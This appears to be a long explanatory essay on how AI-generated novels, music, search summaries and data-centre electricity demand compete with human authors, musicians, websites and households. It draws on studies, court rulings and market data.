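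Revenue per book can fall as a sample accumulates older titles, even without any AI. In an imaginary market, authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each novel earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. A sample that starts in the first quarter of 2023 contains 100 books, with quarterly revenue of $100,000. By the first quarter of 2026 it contains 1,300 books, 100 of them new, with quarterly revenue of $220,000. The number of books has grown 13-fold and revenue only 2.2-fold, so revenue per book has fallen from $1,000 to $169, although new novels still earn $1,000 in their first quarter.

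Counts from outside the sample better show how fast supply is growing. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite figures from Bowker, which registers American ISBNs, showing more than 3.5 million self-published titles in 2025, up 38.7% from 2024. They also cite economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel, who found that the number of new releases has almost tripled since 2022.

The 90-day comparison avoids the problem because it follows every book for the same time after release. It is the study's best evidence that human authors are earning less per book, but it doesn't show why. Revenue per book rose in 2024 for all three groups, then fell below its 2023 level in 2025. AI-heavy books were already spreading in 2024, so something else must also have affected earnings. More human authors entering the market would lower revenue per book in the same way as AI does.

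The mix of authors writing books with no AI text may also have changed. If some of the better-selling authors started using AI after 2023, their new books no longer counted in this group, and its average would have fallen even if the remaining authors earned as much as before. Following the same human authors from 2023 to 2025 would show whether this happened.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a general slump is unlikely, because earnings rose in fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and least. That fits dilution, but fantasy and horror is only one genre, and its earnings could have risen for other reasons. The researchers also compared months and genres, and found that books with no AI text held about 88% of top-25 places where AI-heavy books were rarest and 63% where they were most common. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because other books make up a smaller share of a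 genre that has more AI-heavy books.

Subscriptions also seem to matter. Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, lets members borrow books without paying for each one. The lead of books with no AI text over AI-heavy ones, measured by share of sales, was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres with many titles in the programme than in genres with few. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that where many titles are enrolled, the books compete for the same pool of borrowing. Readers may also be more willing to try an unknown author when the book costs nothing extra. The researchers describe all these comparisons as associations.

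False alarms by the detector are a smaller worry. In tests, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts. If that rate applied independently to each passage, a 200-passage novel would have about an 8% chance of at least one false flag, so some entirely human novels were probably grouped with those containing a little AI text. But false flags on more than a quarter of a novel's passages are very unlikely. AI-heavy books also had a smaller share of sales than of titles at every cutoff the researchers tried, from 10% to 50%.

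The sales shares put an upper limit on the direct loss. If every purchase of an AI-heavy book replaced a purchase from the other groups, AI-heavy books had taken about a fifth of those groups' potential sales in the sample by mid-2026. If readers bought every AI-heavy book in addition to what they would have bought anyway, the loss was zero. The actual loss is probably in between, since genre readers have limited time and money, but cheap new books also lead some people to read more. The researchers acknowledge that readers may benefit from the greater choice and lower prices.

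### What readers prefer when they don't know the author

AI-heavy novels sell half as well on average, but this does not show that AI writes worse than people. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared the two directly in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American master's programmes in creative writing. The writers were paid $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 famous authors, including Margaret Atwood, Salman Rushdie and Han Kang. Three AI models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions, with a description of what should happen in the passage and 20 samples of the author's work.

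Readers then saw pairs of passages, one by a person and one by AI, without knowing which was which. In one task, they chose the better-written passage. In another, they also saw the famous author's original passage and chose the one closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 people with college degrees but no special training in writing.

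In a further round, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors and fine-tuned (further trained) a separate version of GPT-4o on each author's work. The table shows the results as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that readers favoured the AI passage and a value below 1 means that they favoured the human one.

| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
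|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 8.16 |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 |
| General readers, style | 1.06 (no clear preference) | 16.65 |

Before fine-tuning, general readers preferred the AI's writing, while trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's writing. The researchers estimate that trained writers would choose the fine-tuned passage as better written 58% of the time, and general readers 70%.

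*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a similar reversal. Expert judges chose the human passage in 82.7% of cases when the AI had only instructions, but chose the AI passage in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. The 131 lay judges preferred AI throughout. They tended to cite clarity and ease of reading, while the experts wrote about voice, imagery and syntax. The 28 experts and 50 authors appear to be the same as in the earlier paper, so this is not independent confirmation. The paper adds interviews with 21 of the writers, many of whom lost confidence in their own judgement when they learned that they had preferred AI.

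The experiments provide little evidence about whole novels, which need a plot that holds together for hundreds of pages. General readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. The human writers were imitating another author, using 20 samples and whatever they had read before, while the fine-tuned models were trained on that author's complete works. No reader had to choose between an AI imitation of Atwood and a new book by her. However, the models tested are more than two years old, and current ones are much more capable.

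The Amazon study may also have missed books written with fine-tuned models. Pangram recognised 97% of the passages from models given only instructions, but just 3% of those from fine-tuned models. If self-publishers used fine-tuned models, the study would have put some of their books in the group with no AI text. A growing number of poorly selling AI books in that group could lower its average revenue even if no human author earned less. Nobody has measured how much of the fall this explains, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the study used a newer version of Pangram that is better at catching disguised AI text, and fine-tuning a model takes more effort than typing a prompt.

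### Competing by quality and by volume

The reading experiments concern competition on quality, in which an author loses a sale because the reader prefers another text. She may win the next sale by writing a better book. In competition by volume, she loses sales because readers have so many other books to choose from, even though each has only a small chance of being picked. Writing a better book still helps, but as the number of rivals grows, she would have to keep improving just to earn the same.

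The typical AI-heavy book on Amazon adds to the volume of books for sale, but a few compete for the top places because many readers like them. One author sold $1.7 million worth of books with only eight titles, to readers who had plenty of human-written alternatives. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude from the Amazon data that AI reshaped the market by volume, but they go too far in saying that it didn't compete on quality at all.

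The top-earning AI-heavy books overlap more with existing books than top-earning books with no AI text do. The researchers looked for distinctive phrases of at least five words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge snapshot of the web. Such phrases covered 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI-heavy books, 37.7% in the 50 top-earning books with no AI text, and 19.1% in a comparison group of 200 award-winning books. Among AI-heavy bestsellers, those with more of these phrases also earned more. This overlap does not show that the AI copied any particular book.

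The two kinds of competition can reinforce each other. In the small genre with 100 human-written and 100 AI-generated novels, human authors earned $667 each while their books sold twice as well as the AI-generated ones. If the AI-generated novels became equally appealing, that would fall to $500. Cost would not stand in the way. Fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words of raw text cost a median of $81 per author in the experiment, whereas the trained writers would charge about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. (The $81 leaves out the work of turning raw text into a coherent novel.)

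Labels might slow this down if readers avoid books they know to be AI-generated. Neither the experiments nor the Amazon data can test this, because the readers in both did not know which books were AI-generated. Readers could also buy AI-generated novels despite a label if they are cheap enough.

### Songs and shared royalty pools

Unlike a bookseller, a music streaming service typically puts part of its subscription revenue into a pool and divides the pool among artists according to how often people play each song. If the pool for one month is $1,000,000 and subscribers play songs 100 million times, each play is worth one cent, and a singer with 100,000 plays earns $1,000.

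Now somebody uploads a million AI-generated songs. If nobody plays them, the singer still earns $1,000, because her share of the pool depends on plays, not on the number of songs. If listeners move 3% of their listening to the AI songs, and her plays fall by the same proportion, she has 97,000 plays and earns $970.

The singer can lose almost as much even if she keeps all her listeners. Suppose fraudsters use bots to play the AI songs three million times. She still has 100,000 plays, but the total is now 103 million, so each play is worth 0.97 cents and she earns $971. The fraudsters collect about $29,000. If the service detects 85% of the fake plays and doesn't count them, 450,000 remain and she earns about $996.

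The French streaming service Deezer has published the most detailed figures on AI music. Fully AI-generated songs made up roughly 10% of its daily uploads in January 2025 and 18% that April (The Next Web, *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI*, 2026). The share rose to 39% in January 2026, or 60,000 songs a day (Music Business Worldwide, *Number of fully-AI tracks uploaded daily*, 2026), and to 44% in April, or 75,000 a day (MusicRadar, *Daily deliveries keep increasing*). Deezer reported in July that the number had reached about 90,000 a day in June, and that AI songs made up more than half of all uploads on peak days (*AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026).

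Yet these songs account for only 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent. At that rate, genuine plays of AI songs make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays. Deezer removes fraudulent plays from its royalty calculations and describes the effect on human artists' royalties as minimal. Its assessment relies on its own detection tools, which it also sells to others, but a loss of under half a percent would be small.

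Deezer began detecting AI-generated songs in January 2025. It keeps them out of its automatic recommendations and editorial playlists, and since June 2025 it has labelled them for listeners. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete AI songs used for fraud and those that nobody had played for six months. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) announced a switch that hides AI-generated music from a user's searches, due before the end of the year. Other services have stricter rules. Bandcamp bans AI-generated songs and Tidal does not pay for them, according to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated* (2026).

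### Why AI novels sell better than AI songs are heard

AI-heavy novels reached a fifth of sales in the Amazon sample, while AI songs account for at most 3% of plays on Deezer. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Amazon sample contains only books released since 2023, whereas Deezer's figure covers all listening, including songs from decades ago. AI songs would have a larger share of plays among songs released since 2023, but Deezer doesn't publish that number. The difference also arises because many listeners replay old favourites, while romance readers who finish one novel usually want another.

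Much of the AI music on Deezer exists to collect royalties from fake plays, so its uploaders don't need listeners. But writers who publish AI-heavy novels are looking for readers, and many find them.

Deezer's rules must account for some of the difference, because songs that no playlist recommends have few ways to reach listeners. It is hard to say how much without figures from a similar service that has no such rules. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated song in their playlists. In a survey in eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. One song is not much, but the finding suggests that AI music reaches more listeners where nobody labels it or keeps it out of recommendations.

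Listeners can seldom recognize AI music by ear. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97% of people failed to tell which songs were AI-generated after hearing two AI songs and one human one. But many dislike the idea of AI music. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that the data company Luminate found that interest in AI music was falling and that listening had shown no lasting rise to match the rise in uploads. Labeling songs as AI-generated therefore gives these listeners information that they can seldom get by listening.

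The danger to musicians may still grow. A study by CISAC, an international body of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy projects that nearly 25% of creators' revenue will be at risk by 2028, up to €4 billion. Losses on Deezer so far are far below that projection. Deezer's experience suggests that the result depends heavily on how platforms handle recommendations and fraud.

### Dilution in court

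Novelists can sue the companies that trained AI models on their books, although they cannot remove rival books from Amazon's rankings. Bruni's *Training on Trial* counts nearly a hundred active American copyright lawsuits against developers of generative AI, most of them about training. The developers usually rely on fair use, a rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. To decide whether copying is fair, courts consider its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it.

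In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, thirteen authors objected to Meta's use of their books to train its Llama models. Judge Vince Chhabria considered three ways in which training could harm the market for a book. The model might reproduce the book, but neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. The authors might lose fees for licensing their books as training data, but Chhabria held that this argument was circular, because any copying allowed without payment deprives the owner of a fee. The model might also help people produce countless competing books, an argument called market dilution, which he considered by far the most promising of the three.

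Meta argued that competition from books that copy nothing protected is legitimate and should not count against fair use. Chhabria disagreed, reasoning that a romance novel generated by a language model can substitute for one by a human author even if the two have no sentence in common. Earlier fair use cases could ignore such indirect effects because a single new work hardly affects the market for an old one, but a language model can generate millions of works. He expected little harm to famous authors, whose readers specifically want their books, and more to newcomers, so that AI might keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed.

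Meta won nonetheless. The plaintiffs had not mentioned dilution in their complaint and offered no real evidence for it, while Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no visible effect on their sales. Chhabria noted that evidence was missing on whether Llama itself can write such books, whether they compete with the plaintiffs' books, how many sales they take, and how that compares with a world in which developers may not train on copyrighted books without permission.

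The Amazon study helps answer the middle two questions, at least for self-published genre fiction, but not the first, because it does not identify which models wrote the books. The last question is the hardest because the right comparison is with models trained only on licensed or old books, and those models might also produce plenty of romances. In the reading experiment, training on an author's complete works made the imitations much more appealing, which is a clue. But the models had already been trained on many other books, and removing those might have a larger or smaller effect. Chakrabarty and colleagues also argue that the experiment contradicts Chhabria's view that famous authors are safe, but it does so only for readers who want the style and don't care whose name is on the cover.

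Judge William Alsup of the same court had rejected the dilution theory two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. According to Bruni, he found it too speculative and saw no causal link between the model's output and harm to the market for the plaintiffs' books. He compared the plaintiffs' complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an explosion of competing works, according to Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs*.

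The judges disagree about whether copyright protects only against copying or also protects the incentive to write. On the first view, more new books are a success, whoever or whatever writes them. On the second, a technology that makes writing unprofitable for people defeats copyright's purpose. The comparison with schoolchildren is weak on scale, because a class takes years to learn to write and will never produce millions of novels, but it is stronger on principle, because the law has never protected authors from new competitors. The US Copyright Office has accepted the argument that AI-generated work can harm authors by diluting the market, while acknowledging that this is uncharted territory.

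*Bartz* ended in a settlement that compensates for Anthropic's downloading of millions of books from pirate libraries, not for competition from AI-generated work. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that a judge approved the $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026, with about $3,000 before fees for each of some 482,000 works.

The Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training when it decided *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* on 29 September 2026. It held that ROSS did not make fair use of short summaries of legal points from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters, when it used them to train a competing search tool. Unlike both California judges, the court counted the loss of a possible market for licensing training data, as Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) explains. But the tool only retrieved passages from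 existing judgments, and the court expressly distinguished it from generative AI. Mondaq's *Third Circuit Addresses Fair Use In AI Training* notes that the court left open whether a flood of competing works counts as market harm. The large combined case against OpenAI and Microsoft was still pending on 2 November, according to The Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

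Even if courts accept the dilution theory, the number of AI-generated novels may not fall. Chhabria expects developers who lose on fair use to pay for licences, which would give authors some income but allow the models to keep producing novels. The theory also covers only authors whose books a developer has copied, so a novelist whose books no developer has copied for training has no claim under copyright law if she loses readers to AI-generated novels.

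## Websites whose readers get answers from AI instead

When a search engine answers a question with AI, the answer competes for readers' time with the web pages that supplied the information. AI-generated novels likewise compete with other people's books.

Suppose a gardening site pays a writer $200 for a guide to this spring's flower shows. Google sends the guide 4,000 visitors a month for three months, after which nobody needs it. At $20 of advertising per thousand page views, the guide earns $240, a profit of $40. Then Google starts answering questions about flower shows itself. Its software draws on the guide and several other pages, writes a short summary with the dates and prices, and puts it above the links. Many people who wanted only a date now read it there and go no further. If visits fall by 40%, the guide earns $144, which is less than the writer's fee, and the site has no reason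 to commission another next spring. (The advertising rate is realistic. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, use a range of about $9 to $31.)

The site also loses people who might have subscribed or come back. A site without advertising, such as Wikipedia, loses people who might have donated or volunteered.

Google made AI summaries, which it calls AI Overviews, part of ordinary search in the United States in May 2024. According to Thubron's *Google ordered to let publishers in UK opt out*, they now have more than 2.5 billion users a month, and AI Mode, Google's more conversational version of search, has over a billion.

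Older services that gathered links to other people's work mostly helped the sites they linked to. When Google News was unavailable in Spain, traffic to Spanish publishers fell, according to research that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite. A list of headlines helps people find articles, but an AI summary can replace them, because a reader who has the answer may not need the article.

### Clicks with and without a summary

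In March 2025, 900 American adults let the Pew Research Center record their web browsing. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and Pew repeated each one in April to see whether it produced an AI summary. About 18% did. Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

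These figures alone don't show that the summaries kept people from clicking, because Google adds them to some kinds of search more than others. Summaries appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those with ten words or more. Someone who types the name of a bank wants the bank's website, while someone who asks when the next full moon is may never have meant to visit a site. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the Pew data, adjusting for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. The gap remained, but the researchers say their data cannot establish the cause.

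In an experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) paid American desktop Chrome users to install a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. A control group saw Google's normal pages. Over 95% of participants in these two groups noticed no change or were unsure.

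PPC Land, a trade news site, reports the figures from the revised paper of June 2026. Google produced an AI Overview for about 41% of searches. On those searches, the overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by about 40%, from an average of 0.62 for people for whom the extension hid it to 0.37 for people who saw it. With the overview, 73% of searches led to no website, compared with 54% when it was hidden. The two groups behaved alike on searches that produced no overview, so the difference did not come from the groups themselves.

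The 40% applies only to searches with an overview. Spread over all searches, the loss is 0.41 × 0.25, or about 0.10 clicks per search. The control group made 0.53 clicks to outside websites per search, so without overviews it would have made about 0.63. On these figures, Google's overviews reduced these users' visits to other websites by about a sixth. Links inside the overviews did little to make up for this. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) reports that they produced about 7% of the clicks on searches with an overview.

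It is less clear who gained. Both groups gave the same ratings for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it, although a five-point scale could easily miss a saving of half a minute per search. Clicks on advertisements did not change either. Google may instead benefit by keeping users who would otherwise take their questions to a rival's chatbot.

The researchers sent a third group to AI Mode for every search. These people made 0.36 clicks per search and rated the experience more than a point lower, but so many of them dropped out or got around the extension that the comparison is only suggestive.

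### Google's claim of fewer but better visits

Google disputes that its AI features harm the web. In *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025), its head of search, Liz Reid, gave no figures but wrote that total clicks to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. She added that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where people don't quickly return to the results. According to Reid, people search more than before, and traffic is moving from some sites to others, such as forums, videos and podcasts.

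Agarwal and Sen's experiment contradicts the claim about quality. If overviews mainly removed idle clicks, the remaining visits should have been longer. But people who saw overviews were just as likely to press the back button or leave within ten seconds, and they spent no more time on the sites they visited. They also did not search more, but this is weaker evidence against Reid's claim that searching has increased, because two weeks may be too short for people to learn to ask new kinds of questions.

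Only Google can check the total number of visits its search engine sends to websites, but Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers, has data on some of them. Visits from Google Search to its clients' sites fell by 40.2% in the year to July 2026, after falling 21.9% the year before, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*. An earlier analysis of Chartbeat's data, in Search Engine Journal's *Search Referral Traffic Down 60% For Small Publishers, Data Shows*, found that small publishers did worst, losing 60% of their search traffic over two years, while large publishers lost 22%.

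Both sides could be right. Chartbeat's clients are mostly news and media companies, which may be losing visitors to forums and video sites. AI Overviews may also be causing only part of the decline. Visits from Google Discover, a feed that recommends articles to people who haven't searched for anything, fell by 34.3% in the same year, although Google now puts AI summaries there too.

Monthly page views across Chartbeat's clients fell from about 32 billion in 2025 to 31.1 billion in the first seven months of 2026. The drop was small because Google Search supplied only 9% of page views in 2024 (now 5%) and loyal readers kept coming. But the number of new readers fell by 14% over two years. A newspaper can survive with its existing readers for some time, but it needs new ones to replace those who cancel. Chatbots send hardly any, since all AI services together account for about 0.01% of traffic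 in Chartbeat's data.

### Wikipedia's readers and its editors

Wikipedia carries no advertising and depends on volunteers to write and correct its articles. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used its public traffic data in a difference-in-differences study of about half a million articles. They compared visits from search engines to each English article with those to its German and French versions, from December 2023 to December 2024. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, where AI Overviews arrived in May 2024. Most readers of the other two editions live in countries that did not get them by default until 2025 or later.

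After May 2024, search visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and by 4.82% relative to the French ones. That is a loss of about 100 million visits a month.

This is far less than 40%, partly because the estimate averages over readers in other countries, other search engines and the many searches that produced no overview. The estimate is also less certain than the experiment's result. It would no longer be statistically significant if English and German traffic had drifted apart for some unrelated reason by more than 40% of the largest such shift before May 2024. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's measure of search visits.

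Newer figures are harder to interpret. In *New User Trends on Wikipedia* (2025), the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, estimated that people were viewing about 8% fewer pages than in the same months of 2024. The Foundation's *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (2026) confirms that human readership is falling, particularly because fewer people arrive from search engines, but gives no figure. Many bots imitate human visitors, and the Foundation has twice improved its methods for detecting them. It can't apply the latest method to traffic more than 90 days old, because it deletes detailed logs to protect readers' privacy.

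Contributions to Wikipedia won't necessarily fall at the same rate as visits. Someone who wanted only the date of a battle was unlikely to stay and correct the article, so a 5% drop in visits could mean a drop of less than 5% in new editors. The drop could also be larger if a shrinking audience discourages volunteers. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Global Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the number of active editors overall is still declining and that new registrations have dropped steeply, although Wikimedia's media library and database have gained some editors. It links these trends to AI tools but doesn't separate their effect from other causes. Lyu and colleagues, whose study Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite, found that after ChatGPT's release, popular articles resembling its output lost more readers than others. Their evidence that people also edited these articles less was weaker.

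The connection is more direct at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, because asking a question there is itself a contribution. When a programmer asks ChatGPT instead, the site loses a visit, a public question and the answer later visitors would have read. Two studies that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite found that people posted fewer questions and participated less after ChatGPT's release.

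Reddit, a collection of discussion forums, is a counter-example, as AI Overviews may have complemented it rather than replaced it. Zhang and colleagues found that Reddit communities gained more comments and commenters after exposure to the overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan suggest that this is because the overviews link to Reddit unusually often, whereas it seldom ranked near the top of ordinary search results.

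### Lawsuits, opt-outs and payments

Publishers had little leverage over Google, because until 2026 a site that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews had to leave Google's search results as well. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, and the education company Chegg sued Google under American antitrust law. Penske said that by the end of 2024 its revenue from shopping links in articles had fallen more than a third from its peak.

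Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both cases on 30 September 2026. The publishers had argued that they gave Google content in exchange for visitors. Mehta found no such agreement, because publishers let Google read their pages in their own interest and Google never promised them traffic, as Press Gazette's *Penske AI Overviews lawsuit dismissed because 'no formal bargain' struck with Google* explains. Penske also argued that Google was unlawfully tying two products, search and AI summaries. Mehta drew on Penske's own complaint to reject this, reasoning that if readers are content with the summary and don't scroll down to the links, they seem to regard the two as one product. He expressed sympathy for publishers but said antitrust law is no substitute for legislation, according to The Business Times' *Google wins dismissal of Chegg, Penske Media lawsuits over AI overviews*.

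Regulators elsewhere have gone further. In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers leave its AI features without leaving search, and to give them data on how people use their content in those features (Press Gazette, *Google regulation crackdown in UK over AI use of publisher content*). Google may not rank publishers lower in ordinary search results for leaving (Radsch, 2026, *UK Regulator Staunches Google's AI Content Grab*). On 8 October, Turkey's competition authority imposed a similar interim order for news sites, which also calls for terms based on the value of their content (Rijo, 2026, *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*). The European Commission has been investigating Google since December 2025, and five French publishers' groups have since added evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France in July. The maximum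 fine is 10% of Google's global annual revenue, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*.

The right to withdraw may do little for a site that uses it alone. If ten sites publish guides to the flower shows and one opts out, Google can still show the same summary, written from the other nine. The site that left still loses the readers who are content with the summary, and also loses the few who would have clicked on its link there. Agarwal and Sen make this objection to opt-outs in their own account of the experiment. If all ten sites left, Google would have little to summarise, but none of them can count on the others to leave. Digiday's *Google's AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can't safely use* reports that publishers also complain that Google includes them by default and doesn't tell them how many clicks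 its AI features send, so they can't work out whether they would be better off leaving.

Paying websites would directly address their loss of income. The gardening site needs $56 per guide to break even again. Google says that about 400 publishers, including *The Washington Post* and the *Financial Times*, take part in a pilot programme that licenses news for AI (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). Google is also reportedly testing payments to publishers whose content contributes significantly to AI answers. In a survey of 280 media executives, 69% expected some income from AI licensing within three years, though most of them expected only a little, and a fifth expected none (Tobitt, 2026, *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025*).

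Agarwal and Sen add that small publishers have less bargaining power, and that a licence fee doesn't replace the chance to turn a visitor into a subscriber. Such a fee could also leave publishers dependent on Google for income as well as readers.

### Whether AI answers could use up their sources

If sites stop producing pages that no longer make money, AI systems will have less new material to draw on, and their answers could get worse. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan describe this loop but measured only its first step, the loss of visits. The best evidence for the second step, people producing less, comes from Stack Overflow. The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker, and the last step, worse answers, is still conjecture.

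The effect would differ by subject. The information most at risk goes out of date quickly, and only independent writers have a reason to provide it. A good page on pruning roses stays accurate for decades, and an AI system can keep using what it learned from the page after the site has closed. But nobody can answer a question about next spring's flower shows from old pages. The organisers will still publish the dates, because they want visitors, but they won't publish a review saying that last year's show was overpriced.

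AI companies can also pay for knowledge that volunteers used to give away. *Global Trends 2026* describes a growing market in which doctors, scientists and lawyers earn money by training AI models in their fields, while Wikipedia can offer them only the satisfaction of contributing. If enough of them choose the paid work, company-owned AI models could keep improving while public sources that anyone can read, check and correct lose contributors and decline.

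## Households and data centres buying from the same electricity grid

AI systems compete with people for electricity, as well as for sales and readers. Power used by one customer is not available to another. AI companies train and run their models in data centres, most of which take power from the same grid as everybody else.

Some of the most detailed figures on what data centres' demand for electricity costs other customers come from PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States. PJM runs the high-voltage network for 67 million people in the District of Columbia and 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. It also runs the markets where utilities buy power for their customers. Its territory includes Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. No AI system bids in these markets on its own account, unlike in theories where AI systems outbid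 people for land and energy.

### How one auction sets everybody's price

An electricity bill pays partly for the energy a customer uses and partly for capacity, which is a promise by power plant owners to have their plants ready to run when demand is highest. Some plants run for so few hours a year that energy sales alone would not keep them open, and capacity payments are meant to make up the difference. PJM buys capacity in auctions, normally three years ahead.

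*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, describes the procedure. PJM first forecasts peak demand for a year that runs from June to May. Utilities report the large new customers they expect, such as data centres, and PJM adds their demand to its own statistical forecast. It then adds a reserve large enough that supply should fall short on only about one day in ten years.

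Power plant owners offer their capacity at a price, as do firms that promise to cut their consumption when asked. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity. Every accepted offer receives the same price, normally that of the most expensive one. Utilities pay this price for their customers' share of peak demand and pass the cost on to them.

Suppose a small grid needs 100 megawatts (MW) of capacity, including reserves. Its newer plants offer 90 MW at $30 per megawatt per day, and an older one offers 10 MW at $50. The price is therefore $50 for all 100 MW. Then a new data centre needs another 10 MW. The only capacity left is in two very old plants of 5 MW each, whose owners ask $200 and $300.

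| | Before the data centre | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity needed | 100 MW | 110 MW |
| Price per megawatt per day | $50 | $300 |
| Existing customers pay per day | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Data centre pays per day | – | $3,000 |

Demand has risen by a tenth, and the price has risen sixfold. Existing customers pay $25,000 a day more for the same capacity, and the extra money goes to the owners of plants that were already running. The data centre's owner only wanted electricity and may never learn that its purchase raised other people's bills.

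High prices are supposed to attract new plants, which then bring prices down. If someone can build 10 MW of new capacity for $60 per megawatt per day, the two old plants are no longer needed and existing customers pay $6,000 a day. The longer construction takes, the more those customers lose in the meantime.

### The auction of July 2026

PJM's capacity price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year that began in June 2024 and $269.92 for the year after. Every auction since has reached the price ceiling approved by federal regulators, which has been at or close to $330.

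On 14 July 2026, PJM (2026) announced that it had bought 138,318 MW of capacity for the year beginning in June 2028. It paid the ceiling price of $325 per megawatt per day, which comes to $16.4 billion for the year. The same calculation for the year that began in June 2024 gives $2.2 billion.

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) includes a simulation of the auction without a ceiling. The price would have been $554.72 across most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago, and the total $29.7 billion. But the extra $13.3 billion would have bought only 77 MW more, because PJM had already accepted over 99% of the capacity on offer. At this end of the supply curve, a higher price mostly gives more money to the same plants. (The simulation uses the offers that owners actually made, and they might have made different ones without a ceiling.)

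Even at $325, PJM fell 6,831 MW short of its target, or about 4%. The previous auction had also fallen short, by about 6,500 MW, and was the first to leave the whole region below target. PJM expects a reserve of 14.7% above peak demand instead of 20%. It says this raises the risk of blackouts but doesn't make them certain. Households will therefore pay far more than in 2024 for a less secure supply.

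Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, estimates what the auctions would have cost without data centres. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes 38% of the July charges ($6.3 billion) to data centres, and 46% of all capacity charges from the last four auctions ($29.4 billion).

Data centres make up only about an eighth of the peak demand PJM forecast for this auction. Their share of the cost is much larger because the monitor counts their effect on the price everybody pays. In the small grid, the same method would attribute $28,000 of the $33,000 daily charge, or 85%, to the data centre, although it needs only 9% of the capacity. The $28,000 includes the $3,000 that the data centre itself pays, and data centres will likewise pay part of the $6.3 billion.

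### Why the monitor also gives a figure of 9%

According to Utility Dive (2026), an American trade publication, the monitor found that data centres accounted for 9% of the wholesale price of power in PJM from January to July 2026, or $10.48 of $116.53 per megawatt-hour. This is compatible with the 38%, which is a share of capacity charges alone. Those charges made up only 17% of wholesale costs in the first half of 2026, while energy made up 64% and most of the rest paid for transmission lines.

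The two figures also concern different years. Customers in early 2026 were paying prices set in earlier auctions, and the July charges won't reach bills until June 2028. Capacity cost $19.61 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, and the monitor attributed $11.11 of that, or 57%, to data centres. Taking 57% of 17% gives just under 10%, close to the figure for the seven months to July.

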